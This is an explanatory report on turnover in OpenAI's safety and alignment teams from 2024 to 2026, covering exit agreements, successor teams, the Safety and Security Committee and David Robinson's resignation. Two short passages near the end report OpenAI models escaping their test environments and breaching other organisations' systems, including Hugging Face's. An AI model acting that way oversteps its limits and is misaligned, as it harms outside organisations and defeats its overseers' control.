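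The team's design looks like the deeper cause. Its computing power depended on quarterly decisions by executives who also had products to ship, and its main protection was Sutskever's standing with them, which he lost in a few days. Nobody had defined what would count as a breach, so none could be proved. With a fixed amount for each quarter, Leike could have shown exactly when OpenAI fell short.

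Leike had seen part of this problem in 2023, when he told Filan that his team could not serve as an auditor because it was not independent of OpenAI. He said he worried most about a situation in which a new model might be worth a billion dollars a week and the alignment experts were uneasy about it but could not say for certain that it was unsafe. He hoped that better measurements would settle such cases. Until they did, the people under pressure to release the model would make the decision. Only the board could overrule them, and the crisis had removed several of the directors most likely to do so.

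## How the 2024 departures and their repair compare

Safety staff began leaving OpenAI in February 2024, three months before Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever resigned, and kept leaving until the end of the year. As in 2021, OpenAI had to find new leaders for alignment and safety and decide where in the company they belonged. It had many more employees to choose from this time, but John Schulman, Johannes Heidecke and Joshua Achiam, who each took over part of the work in 2024, had all left or announced their departure by July 2026.

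### How many people left

The most widely quoted estimate of the departures comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI's governance staff in April 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his estimate that about 30 people at the company had worked on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained that August.

Kokotajlo published no list, but the public names fit his total. Goldman names ten people who had left: Leike, Sutskever, Schulman, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeff Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. Adding Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Pavel Izmailov and Leopold Aschenbrenner makes fourteen, the difference between 30 and 16. The match may be a coincidence, since Kokotajlo may have counted different people and OpenAI reportedly fired Aschenbrenner, but it makes his estimate hard to dismiss as an exaggeration. By the end of August, seven of the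 twelve people who wrote the Superalignment team's main paper had left.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record on both capability and safety, believed in its scientific approach to risk, and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The reply did not include a figure of OpenAI's own.

The earlier loss was a larger share of the company. Eleven people left for Anthropic around the end of 2020. Jacob Hilton's figures imply that OpenAI had about 300 employees in August 2022, and it was presumably smaller when the eleven left, so they made up more than 3.5 percent of it. OpenAI had about 400 employees in 2023 and kept growing, so the fourteen people who left in 2024 made up less than 3.5 percent. Neither count includes people who left for unrelated reasons.

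OpenAI's loss of alignment researchers was worse in 2024 than in the 2020 split. In 2020 it lost mostly leaders and model builders. None of the seven members of the main alignment team went to Anthropic, although three had gone elsewhere by August 2022. In 2024, nearly half of a much larger group left within about seven months.

Some prominent AI researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, saw little to regret in the departures because they thought people exaggerated the danger from AGI, which such sceptics expected to be decades away. But Goldman points out that AGI safety researchers had produced some of the best methods for controlling existing models, such as RLHF. OpenAI could therefore lose research useful to its products even if the sceptics were right about the timing.

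### Separate exits

Dario Amodei's group left largely to build one company. Kokotajlo described the 2024 departures very differently, as people "individually giving up" without any coordination.

They also went to different places. Leike, Schulman and Wu joined Anthropic, Saunders went to the evaluator METR, and Sutskever founded a company. Kokotajlo and Miles Brundage each went on to run a nonprofit. Lilian Weng, who had led OpenAI's safety systems team, joined Thinking Machines, a startup founded by Mira Murati.

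The split that produced Anthropic probably made the 2024 departures easier. In 2020, an alignment researcher who was unhappy at OpenAI could move to DeepMind, look for a university post or help start something new. By 2024, Anthropic was an established company doing much the same research on models of similar quality, and some of its staff were former colleagues. Leaving therefore took much less courage, and researchers could do it without planning it together.

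Because the fourteen left separately in 2024, OpenAI also could not have kept them all by reaching an agreement with one person. In 2020, Amodei had conditions for staying, which Altman could accept or reject. The separate exits let OpenAI fill the posts one at a time, but each departure gave the remaining staff another reason to reconsider their own jobs.

Their motives probably varied as well. Kokotajlo suspected that many shared his belief that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it, though he said he couldn't speak to the reasoning behind every resignation. But Schulman, in the farewell note in *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic*, wrote that he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He said he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment, and that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area".

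A co-founder on good terms with his colleagues had reasons to be polite, so the note is limited evidence about the company. But it is specific, and he could have left that sentence out. He also left Anthropic after about half a year, which suggests that he was looking for the right job, not just a safer company.

### From cordial farewells to public criticism

OpenAI and Amodei praised each other when he left in 2020. Several people who left in 2024 went to the press or to politicians. Leike published his reasons within days, and Saunders testified to the US Senate. In August, Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote to Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's SB 1047, that OpenAI's complaints about the bill "do not seem in good faith".

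Kokotajlo told Goldman that in 2022 people at OpenAI and elsewhere in the industry had planned to test models for long-term dangers, get companies to commit to a response if a model crossed a threshold, and then use those commitments as a template for legislation. He called OpenAI's opposition to the bill "a betrayal" of that plan. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying departments had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish.

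The criticism continued after 2024. Steven Adler, another safety researcher, warned publicly about the race to build AGI, which Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called "a race towards the edge of a cliff" (Fortune, 2025).

The employees who left OpenAI in 2024 had more public attention than those who left in 2020, though they were not necessarily angrier. OpenAI also soon lost a tool that had kept former employees quiet.

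### The exit agreements

Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox in May 2024 that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an unusually restrictive agreement. In the passage Willison reproduces, Piper writes that it forbade them for life from criticising the company, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was often worth millions of dollars. Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth.

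Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the provision and that he had not known about it, as Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. The first point is less reassuring than it sounds, because such a threat works without being carried out. A few days later OpenAI sent former employees a memo saying it had not cancelled any vested shares and promising not to, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Releases Former Employees From Controversial Exit Agreements*. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and released former staff from it, unless the clause was mutual.

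The secrecy had made it impossible to know what anyone's silence meant. The forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements. It asked former employees to say publicly if they were free to speak. One who replied had received a release by email, but noticed that it did not clearly allow any mention of the old agreement. OpenAI gave that person permission when asked, but others may not have asked.

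People disagreed about how much the agreement prohibited. The post initially described one clause as covering almost anything that might harm OpenAI's business. Hilton, who had been subject to an agreement himself, read it as a ban on stealing the company's business relationships. He still thought it highly inappropriate that OpenAI had used such agreements so widely and aggressively.

Dropping the clause left other pressures in place, and another signer, who had gone on to METR, thought these did more to discourage criticism. Confidentiality agreements cover most of what an employee sees, and a company can punish critics informally by refusing to collaborate or by making life harder for their friends on the staff. Many researchers also want to look neutral. Even a director could feel such pressure. According to Fortune, Altman had berated Helen Toner, then on the board, for co-writing a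 paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI.

### What the earlier leavers may have signed

OpenAI had used agreements of this type since at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, so they existed when the Anthropic group left. The threat to take back shares seems to have been newer. A commenter who worked at OpenAI in 2017 pointed out that nobody could own shares in a nonprofit, so the threat applied only to people employed after 2019. The Amodeis and their colleagues left after that date.

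It is not clear which of them signed. The post's list of possible signers in important positions included Jack Clark and Paul Christiano, but the list was compiled from employment records, without knowledge of who was bound. Some people on it were not bound. Geoffrey Irving, who led the alignment team before Christiano, said he had never signed. Beth Barnes, who had helped Christiano's team in 2020, said she had signed but that OpenAI had recently released her.

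The best evidence on whether the 2024 release covered Anthropic's leaders is a comment by Piper, who had spoken to many former employees. She wrote that OpenAI had widely released people from their non-disparagement agreements, except those with mutual agreements, a group that "includes Sutskever and likely also Anthropic leadership". In a mutual agreement, OpenAI also promises not to disparage the person leaving. Nobody has published an agreement that any of Anthropic's founders signed.

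Any such agreement seems to have had little effect recently. In June 2026 Dario Amodei told Bloomberg that there was no point arguing with people you don't trust, and reporters have published long extracts from his private notes. He may never have signed one, OpenAI may have released him privately, or its lawyers may not want to sue a competitor over remarks like these.

This uncertainty makes the polite statements of 2020 and 2021 weak evidence that the people who left had few complaints. Silence from Clark or the Amodeis could have reflected a contract, good manners or a wish to avoid a fight while they were raising money. Christiano's comments from 2021 are stronger evidence. He recommended OpenAI as a place to do applied alignment work, and although an agreement could have stopped him from criticising the company, nothing in the published terms required him to recommend it.

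### The successors

OpenAI replaced Christiano with Leike, an outsider with his own research programme, who stayed for more than three years. When Leike left, OpenAI gave the work to Schulman, a co-founder of the company who had helped develop InstructGPT. He was about as well qualified as anyone on the staff, but he left less than three months later.

| Person | Work they led | Took over | Gave it up |
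|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Alignment | January 2021 | May 2024 |
| John Schulman | Alignment | May 2024 | August 2024 |
| Lilian Weng | Safety systems | Before the 2024 departures | November 2024 |
| Johannes Heidecke | Safety systems | 2024 | July 2026 |
| Joshua Achiam | Mission Alignment | September 2024 | By February 2026 |

Of the appointments in the second repair, Heidecke's came closest to succeeding. He joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021, after the first split, and later succeeded Weng as head of safety systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* credits him with work on model alignment, rewards based on written rules, and tests for dangerous capabilities. He held the post for about two years, longer than anyone else who took over a safety group in 2024.

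The preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons, was less stable. OpenAI moved its head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the job by April 2025 to do hands-on work on AI for healthcare. OpenAI then divided the team's work among several groups, overseen by an internal committee that Sandhini Agarwal chaired.

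Agarwal left in July 2026, the same month as the news about Heidecke. Axios's *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, also left, after less than a year there. Not all of these departures reflect a dispute about safety. OpenAI was preparing to go public, and its chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy left in the same period, the deputy for health reasons. One of Axios's sources called the departures a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders.

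The turnover matters whatever its causes. The head of a safety team needs time to learn which tests can be trusted and which executives will listen, and much of that knowledge is lost when they leave. Leike was there long enough to develop a plan, recruit people for it and find out he couldn't get the resources, while Schulman hardly had time to start.

OpenAI also had more competition for senior alignment researchers in 2024 than in 2021. Anthropic had only just formed when Leike left DeepMind for OpenAI. By 2024 it had hired Leike and could offer other senior researchers a large team and plenty of computing power.

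### Mission Alignment and the spread of safety work

After the first split, OpenAI kept its main alignment team together under a new name and a new leader. After May 2024, it moved the remaining members of Superalignment to other groups. Kokotajlo said some of them could continue similar projects there. But the research no longer had a single leader who could request computing power for it.

Altman announced OpenAI's Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024, the day Murati announced that she was leaving. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team's purpose was to promote OpenAI's stated mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity. The name is misleading, because Superalignment had a quite different purpose, which was to find a way to control AI smarter than people. Even so, The Next Web calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment,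 and Gizmodo writes that it seems to have been one.

It was also much smaller, with seven employees when OpenAI disbanded it, compared with about 25 on Superalignment at the end. OpenAI moved the seven to other teams by February 2026 and gave their leader, Achiam, the title of chief futurist. He resigned that July, four days before the news about Heidecke, according to Gizmodo. Brundage had been passing some of AGI Readiness's projects to Achiam in October 2024, so when OpenAI disbanded Achiam's team, those projects needed new owners for the second time in sixteen months.

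In July 2026 OpenAI put most of the remaining safety work under one person. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment and is now vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese, as Wong reported in *OpenAI safety head Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle, says Wired*.

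In the memo, which WIRED saw, Chen wrote that demands on safety were increasing because OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and had greatly shortened the time between releases. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

This is close to the reasoning behind Murati's promotion in December 2020 and has the same advantage of involving safety staff early. Critics cited by The Next Web object that a safety team inside the research division has less independence and less power to block a product.

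Chen's explanation makes that objection more pressing. If models come out faster, there is less time to test each one, and Glaese's superiors will judge her partly on the research that produces them. Murati sat at the top of the company and could take a disagreement straight to Altman, whereas Glaese works under a research chief who has just told his staff that release cycles are getting shorter. Axios cites a Wired report that the reorganisation of the alignment teams was messy and coincided with the discovery that OpenAI's models had escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations' systems.

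### A committee that can stop a release

The second repair added a Safety and Security Committee, which the first had lacked. OpenAI set it up in May 2024, two weeks after Leike resigned. At first the committee could only make recommendations, and its leaders included Altman and the directors Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, as Roth reported in *OpenAI has a new safety team*. Altman was therefore supervising his own decisions as chief executive.

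In September, Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who had joined the board a month earlier, became its chair. The committee now has final authority over the release of new models, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026). The committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation but covers the whole company. Leike had worried in 2023 about who would decide if a very profitable model seemed unsafe and nobody could prove it, and on paper that decision now belongs to this committee.

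Christiano joined it in September 2026, more than five years after he left OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation says he will also observe meetings of the for-profit company's board without a vote. When he was appointed, he said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Given that criticism, the company probably did not choose him only to reassure people.

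The committee still depends on what the staff tell it, as the earlier board did. It began with five employees, but Schulman and Weng had left OpenAI within six months and Mądry had moved to other work. Christiano knows enough to ask good questions about a model's tests, but he will need employees who are willing to give him unwelcome answers.

### What 200 safety staff can show

Kolter gave OpenAI's strongest reply to the story of decline at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. He testified that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety, according to The Verge's courtroom report *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. He described several groups:

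- **Safety systems** builds guardrails and evaluates models.
- **Preparedness** applies the company's framework for catastrophic risks.
- **Alignment** helps to train models in ways that fit human values.
- **Model policy** writes the model spec, a document describing how OpenAI wants its models to behave.
- **Other teams** investigate incidents and misuse.

When asked about Superalignment and AGI Readiness, he said that other teams were now doing some of that research.

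Kolter is a credible witness because he works on AI security and, as chair of the committee, should know who does what. But he also had an interest in the answer, since he was defending a company he helps oversee. His connection with it goes back to 2015, when he attended its launch party, according to Fortune (2025).

If the number is right, it rules out the simplest version of the criticism, that OpenAI stopped working on safety after 2024. Two hundred people can run far more tests and investigate far more incidents than the seven on Christiano's team could have, and much of this work hardly existed in 2020.

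Kolter's total is much harder to use as a measure of change. Kokotajlo's count fell from 30 to 16, but he counted only people working on AGI safety, a narrower group than Kolter's. Someone who writes rules for how ChatGPT should discuss medicine would be in Kolter's total but not in Kokotajlo's. Both counts could be accurate, and OpenAI could have gained a hundred people in product safety while losing half of those who worked on more distant dangers.

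Leike's figures from 2023 offer a somewhat better comparison. He said that probably more than a hundred people were working on practical alignment, in addition to the 20 or so on Superalignment. Growing from that total of over 120 to 200 would be an increase of at most two-thirds in almost three years. The true increase may be smaller, because Leike left out some kinds of safety work that Kolter included.

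Kolter's figure also has to be compared with OpenAI's total staff. In August 2022, alignment researchers made up about a tenth of the company. Two hundred people would be a tenth of a company of 2,000 but a twentieth of one of 4,000, and Kolter's count again included people outside alignment.

A head count also doesn't measure authority or computing power. Superalignment had about as many people as Leike had planned for, but it still didn't get the chips. It would be more useful to know how much computing power the 200 people in Kolter's figure control, how many of them work on systems more capable than today's, and how often they have delayed a launch.

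Altman has made it less clear what OpenAI counts as safety. Tech Brew reports that he told the New Yorker in 2026 that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff" and that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". A loose remark in an interview is weak evidence, but it matters because in 2024 Altman had widened the promise of computing power for superintelligence to cover safety work across the company.

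### David Robinson's resignation

In October 2026, another departure raised doubts about the part of OpenAI's safety work that had grown most. David Robinson had led transparency work on the safety team, according to *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle. In three and a half years, he had helped draft the preparedness framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches. He explained his resignation in an Atlantic essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*.

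Leike had wanted more resources for research on future systems, while Robinson, who had worked on the launches themselves, objected to OpenAI's long-standing practice of learning about safety by releasing models. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted from TechCrunch in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He argued that the failures were growing because the models were becoming more capable. One of his examples was OpenAI's own AI breaching systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

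He wanted safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation, and more safety research before companies built more capable systems. He wrote that "the time for trial and error is over," according to Reuters in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. This is stronger than OpenAI's 2024 statement to Fortune because it describes something the company does. But the spokesperson did not name any model that OpenAI had held back. The breach at Hugging Face is also hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI could already manage what it had built.

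Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working and wrote that they tried to make good choices. His account therefore fits with Kolter's testimony, since 200 conscientious people can still have too little time under a launch schedule. But it is a single account, from someone who had just left, and others on the team may see the schedule differently.

Shortly before the essay appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between those dismissals and Robinson's resignation. After three and a half years, Robinson described himself as "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". Rapid hiring explains much of that, but it also means few of his colleagues had been there when OpenAI first rebuilt its safety teams.
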